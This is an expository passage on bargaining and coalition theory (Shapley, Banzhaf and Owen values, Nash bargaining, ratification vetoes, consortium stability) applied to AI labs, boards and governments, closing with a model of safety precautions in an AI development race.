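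Stole and Zwiebel (1996), in *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, studied wage bargaining when contracts can't commit a firm or its employees to wages or continued employment, so the firm or any employee can reopen the negotiation. They looked for wages that nobody could improve by renegotiating, and found that the firm's profit at those wages was a generalised form of its Shapley value.

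The ordinary Shapley value is easy to calculate for a firm that can produce nothing without its staff, if the employees are identical and would earn nothing elsewhere. Management is equally likely to arrive at any point in the order, so its Shapley value is the average of what the firm would earn with each number of employees, from none up to the full staff. For a lab with four engineers, that is the average of what it would earn with zero, one, two, three and four of them.

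| Engineers | Earnings if engineers are substitutes ($ millions) | Earnings if engineers are complements ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 90 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Management's Shapley value | 60 | 40 |
| Engineers' total when separate | 40 | 60 |
| Engineers' total when merged | 50 | 50 |

When the four engineers are substitutes, the lab loses little if one of them leaves, so each has only a weak threat. Together they can threaten to reduce the lab's earnings to zero. When they are complements, each engineer can already do great damage by leaving, so a union would replace four strong threats with one.

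Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio later showed that the payoffs in Stole and Zwiebel's bargaining game are not Shapley values, because workers who bargain earlier gain more than those who bargain later, and more than the firm. They devised another procedure, the Rolodex game, whose payoffs are Shapley values. The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable forecast for some ways of setting wages, but a modeller has to check that the lab uses one of them.

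The thousands of employees at a large lab can have bargaining power as a group even if each is too small to have any alone. *The value of being indispensable* (Stancsics, 2024) considers one indispensable player facing a continuum of small ones, where the total worth grows as *t*^*α* and *t* is the fraction of the small players who take part. The small players together get *α*/(1 + *α*) of the total. If management is the indispensable player and *α* is 1/2, so that a quarter of the staff could produce half the output, the staff get 1/3 and management gets 2/3. If *α* is 2, the shares are reversed. A union of all the staff would get 1/2 in either case, so the staff gain by merging when *α* is below 1 and lose when it is above 1.

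At many labs, individual engineers are probably easier to replace than the staff as a whole. If so, a model that treats the staff as one player overstates what they can extract from management, unless they can act together.

An employer may also respond to the possibility of a union, even if one never forms. In Taschereau-Dumouchel's *The Union Threat* (2010), workers vote on whether to bargain collectively, and a successful vote lowers the firm's profit and narrows wage differences. Firms without a union change whom they hire to prevent one, which also narrows wage differences. A modeller who treats a lab's staff as separate players because they have no union could therefore miss some of a possible union's effect on management.

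### Values that handle mergers differently

Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value averages a player's contributions, but it gives equal weight to every coalition the player could join. The lawyer John Banzhaf introduced it for voting in 1965. When either lab can do the whole hospital project, A has four possible coalitions to join: nobody, B, the government, or both. A adds 1 only when it joins the government without B, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4, and so is B's. The government adds 1 to three of the four coalitions it could join, so its value is 3/4.

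If the labs merge, the merged lab and the government each have a Banzhaf value of 1/2, so the labs' total doesn't change. Lehrer (1988) used this property to characterise the Banzhaf value in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*. As Casajus and Takeng (2024) restate the theorem in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, the Banzhaf value is the only value under which a merged pair always gets the sum of its members' values and the players in a two-player game always split the gains from cooperation equally. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, pictures the merger as one player sitting on the other's shoulders, so that both are present whenever either is.

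Merging the two labs leaves their total Banzhaf value unchanged but can change the government's. The merger lowers the government's value from 3/4 to 1/2 if the project needs only one of the labs, and raises it from 1/4 to 1/2 if the project needs both. The Banzhaf value therefore doesn't guarantee the replacement condition for a single-player model, which concerns predictions for outsiders.

The Banzhaf values of the three separate players also add up to 5/4 when either lab can do the job and to 3/4 when the project needs both, although there is only 1 to divide. They can measure influence but can't describe how money is divided. A probabilistic value is a weighted average of a player's contributions. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), the Shapley value is the only probabilistic value that always divides the exact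 total. The Banzhaf value is the only probabilistic value that is neutral to mergers.

No rule can always divide the exact total, split the gains equally between two players, and ensure that merging never changes the members' combined share. Suppose one did. When either lab can do the whole job, merged labs get 1/2, so A and B must also get 1/2 between them when separate, and the government must get the other 1/2. But if A merges with the government, the pair can do the project without B and gets the full 1. A and the government must then also get 1 between them when separate, which leaves B with nothing. The same argument with B in A's place leaves A with nothing, so A and B can't get 1/2 between them.

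The Owen value instead keeps track of the members inside a merged group. *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers* (2011) compares these groups to labour unions, which form to improve their bargaining position over the total. A modeller first finds the Shapley value of each union as a single player, then divides that amount among its members according to what each could have contributed in dealings with outsiders. Equivalently, the Owen value averages each player's marginal contribution over only the arrival orders in which the members of each union arrive consecutively.

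Suppose lab A and the government could complete a $30 million project without lab B, while lab B and the government could complete only $12 million of it without A. If all three bargain separately, A gets $11 million, B gets $2 million and the government gets $17 million. If the labs form a union, they get $15 million together, with $12 million going to A and $3 million to B. A modeller interested only in the government needs just the labs' $15 million total, while one who wants to know whether B would join can look at the $1 million B gains from the union.

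The Owen value takes the union as given, even if its members would get more by staying separate. If a project worth 1 needs both labs and a third player, each lab gets 1/4 when the two labs form a union and 1/3 when they don't.

### Voting blocs on a board

In a voting game, a coalition is worth 1 if it has enough votes to pass a proposal and 0 otherwise. A voter's Shapley value is then the Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power. It equals the probability that the voter casts the deciding vote when voters add their support one at a time in random order. Each member of a five-person board has a power of 1/5 under any voting rule that treats all members alike.

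Suppose two directors agree to always vote together, so the board has four players, one of them with two votes. Under majority rule, a proposal needs three votes. The bloc is decisive when one or two other directors have already supported the proposal, that is, when it arrives second or third out of four. Its power is therefore 1/2, up from the combined 2/5 the two directors had when voting separately. The power of each of the other three directors falls from 1/5 to 1/6.

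Under unanimity, the last player to agree is decisive, and the bloc is last a quarter of the time. Its members' combined power falls from 2/5 to 1/4, and each other director's power rises from 1/5 to 1/4. As with the project that needs both labs, merging leaves the members with one veto instead of two. But merging doesn't always reduce the members' power when the threshold is high. If a proposal needs four of the five votes, the bloc is decisive when it agrees third or fourth, so its power is 1/2, as under majority rule.

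The other directors can respond by forming a bloc too. Under majority rule, if two of the remaining three do so, the board has two blocs with two votes each and one independent director. Any two of these three players can pass a proposal, so each has a power of 1/3. The first bloc is now worse off than if nobody had formed a bloc, while the independent director's power has doubled from 1/6 to 1/3. The two directors in the second bloc have a combined power of 1/3, the same as before they joined. A modeller who merges one pair of directors therefore needs to know whether the others are also voting together.

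A bloc that holds a majority of the votes has all the power. Anthropic's co-founders form such a bloc in general shareholder votes that need a simple majority, so a modeller predicting one of these votes can replace all the shareholders with one player.

Two voters can form a bloc while both keep their seats. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) describes a proxy agreement that the economist Hans Haller studied, in which one player acts for both and the other no longer contributes anything. Adding a player who contributes nothing doesn't change anyone else's Shapley value, so the agreement has the same effect as a merger. This means you can't tell from a board's membership list how many players it has.

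The index also assumes that every order of support is equally likely. This is reasonable for judging a voting rule before anyone knows what the proposals will be, but less so for predicting votes on a board whose directors have known views. If a five-member board votes on a pause, the two most cautious directors will probably support it early and the two most commercial ones late, which would make the middle director decisive far more than a fifth of the time.

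### What the calculations assume

All of these results assume that a merged group can make its members keep the agreement. When either lab can do the hospital project, a union gives each lab 1/4 and leaves the government with 1/2. The government could then offer B 0.3 to leave the union and sign alone. B would gain 0.05 and the government would keep 0.7. If nothing stops B from accepting, the labs are still two players, even if they have announced a union. The gain from merging is largest when the labs are close substitutes, which is also when the government needs only one of them to defect.

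The payoffs must also be transferable, like the money from hospital contracts and wages. If a lab's safety team won't accept money in place of testing, there is no total to divide and no *D* to calculate. Voting power isn't transferable in this sense either. A bloc of two directors with half the power on a board can't give each director a quarter, and one of them may always decide how both vote.

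The calculation assumes that merging doesn't change any coalition's worth. Two labs that actually pooled their staff and computers might save money, or lose researchers who dislike the change, and either effect could be larger than *D*/6. The Shapley value divides the worth of a deal that includes everyone, so it doesn't measure how likely talks are to fail.

Finally, the worth of a coalition must not depend on what outsiders do. In a race to build more capable AI, what lab A and a government gain from agreeing to slow down depends on whether lab B keeps going. A single number *v*(AG) can't represent that externality. A game with externalities has to specify a worth for each coalition under every way the other players might group themselves.

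## Why bargaining as one can help or hurt

Whether two labs gain by bargaining as one can also depend on who makes offers, who can refuse them and what each side knows about the other, none of which the Shapley value takes into account.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, who also gave his name to the Nash equilibrium, proposed a way to predict the deal that two bargainers will reach. Each party has a disagreement point, which is the utility it gets if talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains,

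(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are their utilities under the agreement and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their disagreement points. Suppose a lab and a government are dividing $100 million, care only about money, and value every dollar equally. If the lab could earn $20 million without a deal and the government nothing, the product is largest when the lab gets $60 million and the government $40 million. The lab keeps the $20 million it could have had anyway, and the two sides split the remaining $80 million equally.

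Nash derived the formula from a few conditions. The parties waste nothing, and parties in identical positions get identical shares. Ruling out agreements they would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome. The scale on which a modeller measures each party's utility doesn't change it either, because doubling one party's utilities doubles every product, so the same agreement still has the largest one. The modeller therefore doesn't have to compare the parties' utilities, whereas setting the weights in Harsanyi's sum requires that comparison.

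Nash's solution favours parties who are less afraid of a breakdown. The government gets two-thirds of the total if its utility is proportional to its money, the lab's is the square root of its money, and neither gets anything without a deal. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had explained why in 1930. At each stage of the talks, the party less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession. Harsanyi later showed that this process leads to Nash's solution.

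### The joint-bargaining paradox

With three parties, the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their three gains. Suppose labs A and B and a government can share a payoff of 1 if all three agree, and get nothing otherwise. If they value money equally, each gets 1/3. If the labs bargain as one player, the product has only two gains, so the government gets 1/2 and the labs split the other 1/2, getting 1/4 each. Harsanyi described this result in 1977, and economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox because most people expect unity to make bargainers stronger.

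The labs lose because they have turned two vetoes into one. The same thing happened in the hospital project that needed both labs.

The paradox can mislead a modeller even if the labs never bargain as one. If A and B keep their separate vetoes but the modeller treats them as one player to save effort, the model predicts that together they will get 1/2, when they will actually get 2/3. The modeller can fix this by squaring the labs' gain in the product, since *y*²(1 − *y*) is largest when *y* is 2/3. This exponent is called a bargaining weight, but choosing the right one requires knowing how many vetoes the group holds.

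### When joining pays

Economists have asked whether the paradox still holds when a group's preferences are modelled more carefully. *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox* (Chae and Heidhues, 2001) proposes a solution that applies Nash's idea twice, once between groups and once among the members of each group. It treats a group as an "institutional player" whose preferences combine those of its members. Under this solution, the paradox remains in pure bargaining, where nothing happens unless everyone agrees, but a group can gain in other situations. The result doesn't seem to depend on the formula used, since Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) proved that several other ways of dividing payoffs among players in groups give the same answer in pure bargaining.

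Partial deals are possible when two labs each negotiate with a different customer. *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, by Chae and Heidhues, studies two cable television companies in separate local markets, each negotiating with its own broadcaster. Neither market affects the other, so it isn't obvious why the cable companies should gain by bargaining together.

To find out, they went back to Zeuthen. They measured how much money a party would give up to avoid a small risk of breakdown, per unit of risk. For a party that gets *x* with a deal and *d* without one, this is

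[*v*(*x*) − *v*(*d*)] / *v*′(*x*),

where *v* is its utility for money and *v*′ is the utility of one more dollar. The parties settle where the two sides' figures are equal. A group's figure is the sum of its members' figures. Chae and Heidhues worked this way because a group that bargains may have no utility function of its own, so a modeller can't always multiply its gain by the other side's.

Suppose two labs each negotiate with a different hospital system over $100 million, and everyone's utility is the square root of their money. If the labs bargain separately, each gets $50 million. If they join and share everything equally, let *x* be what they get from each hospital system, in millions of dollars. Each lab ends up with *x* if both deals succeed and *x*/2 if one fails. Dividing the utility a lab would lose if one deal failed by its marginal utility of money gives about 0.59*x*, or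 1.17*x* for the pair. The same calculation gives 2(100 − *x*) for each hospital system. The bargain makes these two amounts equal, so *x* is about 63, and joining raises each lab's payoff from $50 million to about $63 million.

The labs gain in this example because they bargain more boldly when they know that, if one negotiation fails, they will still have money from the other. Chae and Heidhues call this the fall-back position effect. They also describe a risk-sharing effect, in which two members who split the loss from a breakdown fear it less than one member who bears it alone. Neither effect helps labs that are indifferent to risk. If every party in the example valued each dollar equally, the labs would still get $50 million each.

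### Partners who keep their own vetoes

The paradox also assumes that cooperating labs must act as one player. *On the Neutrality of Coalition Formation in a Pure Bargaining Problem* (Imai and Watanabe, 2005) drops this assumption. In each round of its game, a randomly chosen player proposes how to divide a dollar, and everyone must agree. Before the bargaining starts, players can form coalitions and sign contracts to share whatever the members receive, but each member still makes and answers offers individually. All the players end up in one coalition, and each gets what it would have got without any coalitions. So if A and B agree to pool their winnings but keep their separate vetoes, they still get 2/3 between them.

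That result relies on utilities being proportional to money. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example in which a contract can raise the partners' payoffs. Player 1's utility is proportional to its money, while players 2 and 3 have square-root utilities. Without a coalition, player 1 gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. If players 2 and 3 send a single negotiator with a square-root utility, their joint share falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

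Suppose players 2 and 3 sign a contract that gives player 3 an amount proportional to the square of their joint winnings, and player 2 the rest. Player 3's utility is the square root of what it receives, so it now rises in proportion to the joint winnings, which makes player 3 as tough a bargainer as player 1. Player 1 has to satisfy player 3 to get a deal, and players 2 and 3 can both still make proposals. Their joint share rises to 2/3 if the players lose little by waiting. If player 3 gets 0.6 times the square, it receives 0.27 and player 2 receives 0.40, both more than the 0.25 each had before. Imai uses 0.25 instead of 0.6 and claims that both partners gain, but by the paper's formulas player 3 would then get only 0.11.

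The same two partners can therefore get 1/2, 1/3 or 2/3 of the total, depending on whether they bargain separately, through a single negotiator, or under a contract that makes one of them tough. A government that sees only a joint statement from two labs can't tell which arrangement they are using. Imai points out that the contract has a weakness because it relies on promises about joint winnings that never occur. If the partners can settle how to share the money after the deal is done, they may have no reason to keep to the contract.

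### What people do in experiments

In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two players could bargain with a third separately or form a joint venture first. The theory predicted separate bargaining because only one of the two stood to gain from a joint venture, but a significant share of pairs bargained jointly. Doing so had no significant effect on their payoffs, but it lowered the third player's. *Unity suggests strength* (2003), which appears to report the same experiment, attributes the third player's loss to more frequent breakdowns, which happened because the merged players asked for more.

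In *Decentralized versus collective bargaining*, Berninghaus, Güth and Lechler (2002) also let two players vote on whether to bargain together. Their participants responded sensibly to the strategic situation but did not behave as the Nash solution predicts. A laboratory game differs greatly from talks between AI companies and a government, but these results suggest that labs may form a joint front even if it won't help them, and that a joint front may raise the risk of failure without improving the terms.

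### Vetoes inside a lab

The joint-bargaining paradox concerns members who give up a veto, but a single lab can also gain by keeping an internal one. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government negotiates from a stronger position if it can show that its legislature restricts what its negotiators can concede. The other side then has no reason to hold out for terms that the negotiators cannot grant. Political scientists call this Schelling's conjecture.

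The political scientist Robert Putnam built on the idea in 1988 with his account of two-level games, in which negotiators must reach a deal with each other and win approval for it at home. A negotiator's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of deals that people at home prefer to no deal. A negotiator with a small win-set can get better terms, but if the win-set is too small, no deal will satisfy both sides.

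Suppose a government makes a final offer to a lab on what share of the lab's computing power will be open to audit. The government wants as large a share as possible. The lab's management would accept any share up to 0.8, but the board has to ratify the deal and will accept no more than 0.5.

| | Management decides alone | Board must ratify |
|---|---|---|
| Government will accept any share | Deal at 0.8 | Deal at 0.5 |
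| Government needs at least 0.6 | Deal at 0.8 | No deal |

The veto improves the lab's terms if the government will settle for 0.5. If an audit of less than 0.6 would be useless to the government, the veto prevents a deal that both management and the government wanted. Management might then prefer a weaker board.

In this example, the lab behaves like a single player who would never accept more than 0.5. A similar result holds in longer negotiations. *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately* (Konrad and Cusack 2013) explains that Manzini and Mariotti showed a group can do about as well as if its most reluctant member had negotiated for everyone. So a modeller can sometimes replace a lab whose factions all hold vetoes with one player, as long as that player has the toughest faction's goals rather than an average of all the factions' goals.

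Replacing the factions with a single player works less well when a deal covers several issues. Suppose the board refuses an audit larger than 0.5 only because it fears leaks, while management refuses one larger than 0.8 only because of the cost. If the government offers to keep the auditors on the lab's premises, the board might accept 0.9, and management would then have the lower limit. A model with a single player who always refuses more than 0.5 would therefore give the wrong prediction.

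### When the government can't check the veto

A board's veto improves the lab's terms only if the government believes the board would use it. Management would like the government to think the board is strict whether or not it is, so management's word is weak evidence. Suppose the government thinks the board is strict with probability *p*, and otherwise will accept whatever management accepts. An offer that gives the government 0.5 is sure to succeed. An offer that gives it 0.8 succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so the government gets 0.8(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 0.5 whenever *p* is below 37.5%.

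If the government thinks there is a 30% chance that the board is strict, it will demand 0.8. A lab with a strict board then gets no deal, although both sides would have accepted 0.5. If the government puts the chance at 40%, it will demand only 0.5, and a lab with a lenient board will get the same good terms as one with a strict board. A government that needs at least 0.6 should demand 0.8 at either probability, because it can't make a useful deal with a strict board.

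This problem didn't arise in Schelling's example because the constraint was a law that everyone could read and the legislature had no time to change. A lab could publish a charter that gives its board a veto, but the charter wouldn't show which deals the board would reject. The board could announce a limit, but this would be convincing only if the board would lose something by going back on it. The government could also ask to talk to the board directly, and a lab that was bluffing would have reason to refuse.

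### Boards that can send a deal back

Later researchers tested Schelling's conjecture with formal models and got mixed results. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys traces some of the confusion to the models' assumptions. A small win-set rules out good deals as well as bad ones, so it can help or hurt either negotiator. Many models also put all possible deals on a single line, or assume that the people who ratify a deal treat it as their last chance. In such models, a board that prefers every likely deal to no deal has no influence.

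But a board can often reject a deal and send management back for a better one. Suppose the lab's board would rather accept 0.8 than have no deal, but expects to get 0.6 if talks reopen. It may reject 0.8, and a government that expects this will offer less than 0.8 to begin with. Humphreys models two negotiators who take turns making offers and a third player who must ratify the result and can reject it strategically. All three prefer any agreement to none, and prefer it sooner. The need for ratification then helps a negotiator in a very general class of cases, except when negotiators are very impatient and there is little room for compromise.

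The effect of bargaining as one depends on what the negotiators disagree about. According to Humphreys, negotiators benefit when their own side is united on issues where the two negotiators agree and divided on issues where the negotiators disagree. The effect disappears if each party cares only about its own share of a fixed total. The model therefore applies better to a dispute over safety rules, which affect everyone in a lab, than to one over how to divide a payment.

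The conjecture also applies to threats other than a veto. Humphreys describes a model by Hayes and Smith in which voters can't reject a deal but can replace the negotiator with someone who will change it. A board that can dismiss its chief executive has a similar power. The threat of dismissal may win the lab better terms, but the chief executive might prefer a safer job to better terms.

### How many votes a deal needs

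Many groups give their members votes but no individual vetoes. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo (2024) studied two groups that divide a fixed total, where each group needs a certain share of its members to ratify the deal. A group that needs a larger share of its members to ratify gets more of the total and divides it more equally among them. A larger group gets the same amount as a smaller one but divides it less equally.

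A simplified calculation shows why the threshold matters. Suppose a consortium of labs bargains with a government over a total of 1. In each round, either side is equally likely to make the offer, and if the labs' turn comes, one of them proposes at random. Waiting a round multiplies the value of a deal by *δ*. Let *W* be the total that the labs expect between them and *θ* the fraction of labs that must vote yes. Then

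*W* = ½*δθW* + ½[1 − *δ*(1 − *W*)].

The first term covers the rounds in which the government proposes. The government gives a share to only as many labs as it needs, and each share equals what that lab could expect by waiting. The second term covers the rounds in which a lab proposes. The labs then keep everything except what the government could expect by waiting. Solving for *W* gives (1 − *δ*)/(2 − *δ*(1 + *θ*)).

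| Votes needed among nine labs | Labs' expected total when *δ* is 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Five | 1/6 |
| Six | 1/5 |
| Nine | 1/2 |

A single player in the labs' place would also get 1/2. So a model that treats the consortium as one player gives the right total if the consortium requires unanimity, but three times the right total if it decides by simple majority. Under majority rule, the government can play the labs off against each other, and a lab that fears being left out will accept little. The number of labs does not appear in the formula because doubling it halves what each lab expects and doubles how many labs the government has to pay.

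Delegation can weaken a group in the same way. If only some members can shape a proposal but everyone votes on it, the members left out know they will never get to write a deal that suits them, so they settle for less. The Marriner S. Eccles Institute's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* illustrates this with a 1944 treaty in which the United States and Mexico divided the water of several rivers. The United States got more Rio Grande water, which only Texas could use, and gave up Colorado River water, which went mostly to farmers in California. The Senate had delegated much of the negotiation to a committee whose chair came from Texas. But the treaty needed 64 of 96 votes, which limited how far Mexico could favour one state at another's expense.

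The treaty only illustrates the point, since nobody knows what terms a different committee would have got. It does show that a group can delegate to a negotiator without gaining a veto. A tough negotiator helps if the other side can't go around them. If a committee wants something different from the rest of the group, the other side can get a deal with smaller concessions.

### All-or-nothing deals when values are private

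Two labs can also bargain together without merging by agreeing that either both will accept an offer or neither will. Konrad and Cusack compare this arrangement, which they call weak ties, with separate bargaining and with full integration, or strong ties. In their model, an outsider offers each member one item at a non-negotiable price. For example, a government might offer two labs access to different health datasets. Access is worth between 0 and 1 to each lab, with every value equally likely, and the government doesn't know either value. Under strong ties, the labs tell each other their true values, accept if their combined value covers the combined price, and split the gain equally.

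Their formulas give the following results when the labs' values are independent.

| | Separate | Weak ties | Strong ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per dataset | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a given lab gets access | 50% | 44% | 67% |
| Average payoff per lab | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.137 |
| Government's average payoff | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

With weak ties, the government can lose both sales by charging one lab a high price, so it charges less. The labs gain from this even though they miss some good deals, such as when one lab values access at 0.9 and the other at 0.2. With strong ties, the lab that values access at 0.9 can cover the other's loss, so more deals succeed and everyone does better than under separate bargaining. The labs still prefer weak ties because they get the highest payoff that way, although weak ties also waste the most.

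The ranking changes if the labs' values are related. When both labs always have the same value, neither strong nor weak ties give them more than separate bargaining. When one lab's value is high exactly when the other's is low, the government can predict their combined value. Under strong ties, it charges that full value and leaves the labs with nothing. Weak ties protect the labs better, because the government still doesn't know which lab values its dataset less.

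Only the strong-ties group resembles a single player who holds all the labs' resources. Strong ties require honesty as well as a contract, and Konrad and Cusack assume the labs are honest. Two labs that don't trust each other's figures may be limited to weak ties, and a model that treats them as fully integrated would predict too many deals.

### Groups that turn into one player

A group can bargain harder than any of its members would alone when it doesn't know the least the other side will accept. *The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) studies this case, with a group that makes repeated offers to an outsider. Suppose a consortium offers a government a share of its computing power for audits in return for a permit, and the government's minimum is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. A lab that values the permit at 1 prefers to offer 0.5, which is sure to be accepted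 and leaves it with 0.5. Offering 0.2 would leave it with 0.8 half the time, or 0.4 on average. A lab that values the permit at 0.6 prefers to gamble on 0.2, which leaves it with 0.2 on average instead of 0.1.

The labs would stop disagreeing if they knew the government's minimum, because all of them would then offer that amount. A low offer today helps them find out, since the government will accept it only if its minimum is low. A lab that might be outvoted in later rounds therefore has an extra reason to make a low offer now. Anesi and Buisseret prove that every member favours tougher offers than it would if negotiating alone. They connect this result to experiments in which groups bargained more aggressively than individuals. Psychologists usually attribute that aggression to how people behave in groups, but in this model fully rational members also bargain more aggressively.

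Tougher offers also make the talks more likely to fail. Members who badly want a deal may therefore give up their votes to someone who would make generous offers if sure of staying in charge. In Anesi and Buisseret's model, this continues until one member has all the authority. Bargaining can thus turn a democratic group into a single player, so a modeller who checked the group's decision rules at the start of the talks may need to check them again later.

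### Subgroups that can walk away

The basic Nash solution allows only two outcomes, a deal that includes everyone or no deal. But two members of a three-lab consortium might leave and sign a smaller deal. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, dealt with this by maximising the product of payoffs within the core, the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. However, the core may be empty. For example, three labs might earn 1 together, while any two can earn 0.8 and one alone earns nothing. However the three divide the 1, some pair gets less than 0.8 and could do better by leaving.

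*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) offers a solution for such cases. Under it, a coalition that leaves must divide its payoff by the same bargaining rule as the full group. In the example, a departing pair would split its 0.8 equally, 0.4 each. The full group can then settle on 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The lab with 0.2 would like to leave with one of the others, but neither of them would gain by going with it.

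In this solution, if no pair of labs could leave, any rise in one lab's disagreement point would raise its share. For example, if one lab could get 0.1 without a deal, it would get 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. By contrast, a pair's threat to leave changes the split only if the pair could earn more by leaving than it would otherwise get by staying. If two labs could earn only 0.6 together by leaving, they would get 0.3 each, which is less than the 1/3 each gets from an equal split, so the threat would change nothing.

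This rule also changes the effect of a merger. In the hospital project, when either lab could do the whole job, the government and one lab could leave and get 1/2 each, so the full group has to give the government 1/2 and each lab 1/4. In the other two versions of the project, no player or group can do better by leaving an equal split, so each lab gets 1/3. A merged lab gets 1/2 in all three versions, so the labs don't gain by merging in any of them. Under the Shapley value, they gained when either could do the job. A modeller therefore can't tell whether a merger benefits the labs from the players and payoffs alone, and also has to decide which theory of bargaining fits the case.

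Vohra and Ray also allow a coalition's payoff to depend on what outsiders do, so a member considering leaving must predict whether the others will stay together. In one of their examples, three firms that sell the same product at the same cost form a cartel. In convenient units, the cartel earns 36 in total, or 12 per firm. If one firm left and the other two stayed together, the firm that left would earn 16 and the other two would earn 8 each. But those two could earn 9 each by splitting up, so they would split. The firm that left would then also earn 9, which is less than the 12 it earns by staying, so no firm leaves.

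Small differences between the members can remove this stability. In another version, the firms' unit costs are 1, 3 and 5, and the cartel could earn 121. Any two firms would stay together if the third left. By leaving alone, the firms would earn 64, 36 and about 21.8 respectively, so the cartel would need about 121.8 to keep all three. It falls short by less than 1%, so it can't hold together. A single-player model of these firms would fail even though they would earn more in total together than under any other arrangement.

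Even a consortium that holds together may have to treat its members unequally. Vohra and Ray model three identical firms racing to make a discovery, in which firms that pool their research budgets get more out of them. If pooling is productive enough, any two firms could expect more than two-thirds of the prize's value by leaving out the third, so an equal split among all three can't last. The consortium survives by paying two of the firms more than the third. The gain from pooling has to be very large, though. When firms lose almost nothing from delay, their calculation covers cases in which two firms together achieve about five times the research effort they would manage separately. In such a race, a single-player model could correctly predict the consortium's research spending without showing that one member has much less reason than the others to stay.

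## Consortia in a race: outsiders, exit and free riding

Labs that form a consortium in a race have to worry about the labs that stay out. If two labs slow down to test their models, a third might slow down too, overtake them, or let them pay for safety research that protects everyone. A modeller who treats the two as one player still has to predict correctly how the third will react.

### Teams, safety and enmity

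*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

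A team's utility is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains *es* each time the cut turns a loss into a win. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and its AI is now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

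*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. When *μ* is 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |

Teams with no enmity take full precautions however many of them there are, just as a single team with no rivals would. A modeller who wants to predict the risk can therefore treat them as one player. Their goals don't have to be identical, since two teams with an enmity of 0.5 are just as safe as teams with none. But if each of two teams would hate to see the other win, treating them as one player would predict no risk when the true chance of disaster is 50%.

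The result for zero enmity also holds when every team knows every team's capability. When each team knows only its own capability, the paper's formula gives weak teams less than full safety even at zero enmity, but the derivation divides by zero in that case. Full safety is still an equilibrium, because it gives every team the highest possible utility.

When teams are hostile, information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 2, the chance of disaster is 0% if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. In the last case, the stronger team knows its lead and takes only as many precautions as that lead allows. So labs that tell each other about their progress without merging could increase the risk.

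Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but they found an exception in which having more teams is safer. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and *μ* is 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

### Who gains when two labs merge

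A lab deciding whether to merge also cares about what the race costs. Suppose several labs compete for a prize worth 1 by spending on research, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. A lab that spends *x* while its rivals spend *y* in total earns *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x* on average. It keeps spending until one more unit would raise its expected prize by only one unit, so *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. With *n* identical labs, each spends (*n* − 1)/*n*² and earns 1/*n*² on average.

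| Labs | Each spends | Total spending | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2/9 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 3/16 | 3/4 | 1/16 |

When two of three labs merge, their combined earnings rise slightly, from 2/9 to 1/4. The outsider gains much more, as its earnings rise from 1/9 to 1/4. Total spending falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because the merged labs no longer spend money to beat each other.

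If two of four labs merge, together they earn 1/9 instead of 1/8, while each of the two outsiders earns 1/9 instead of 1/16. The merged lab would do better if its two teams kept competing with each other, as long as the outsiders could see that they were. A lab can therefore have a reason not to behave like a single player, even when one owner controls all of it.

In the safety race, each team's expected utility is also 1/*n*² when no team knows its own or any other team's capability and both enmity and *μ* are 1. Two teams would then gain by merging if the race had three teams but lose if it had four, even though either merger would make the race safer.

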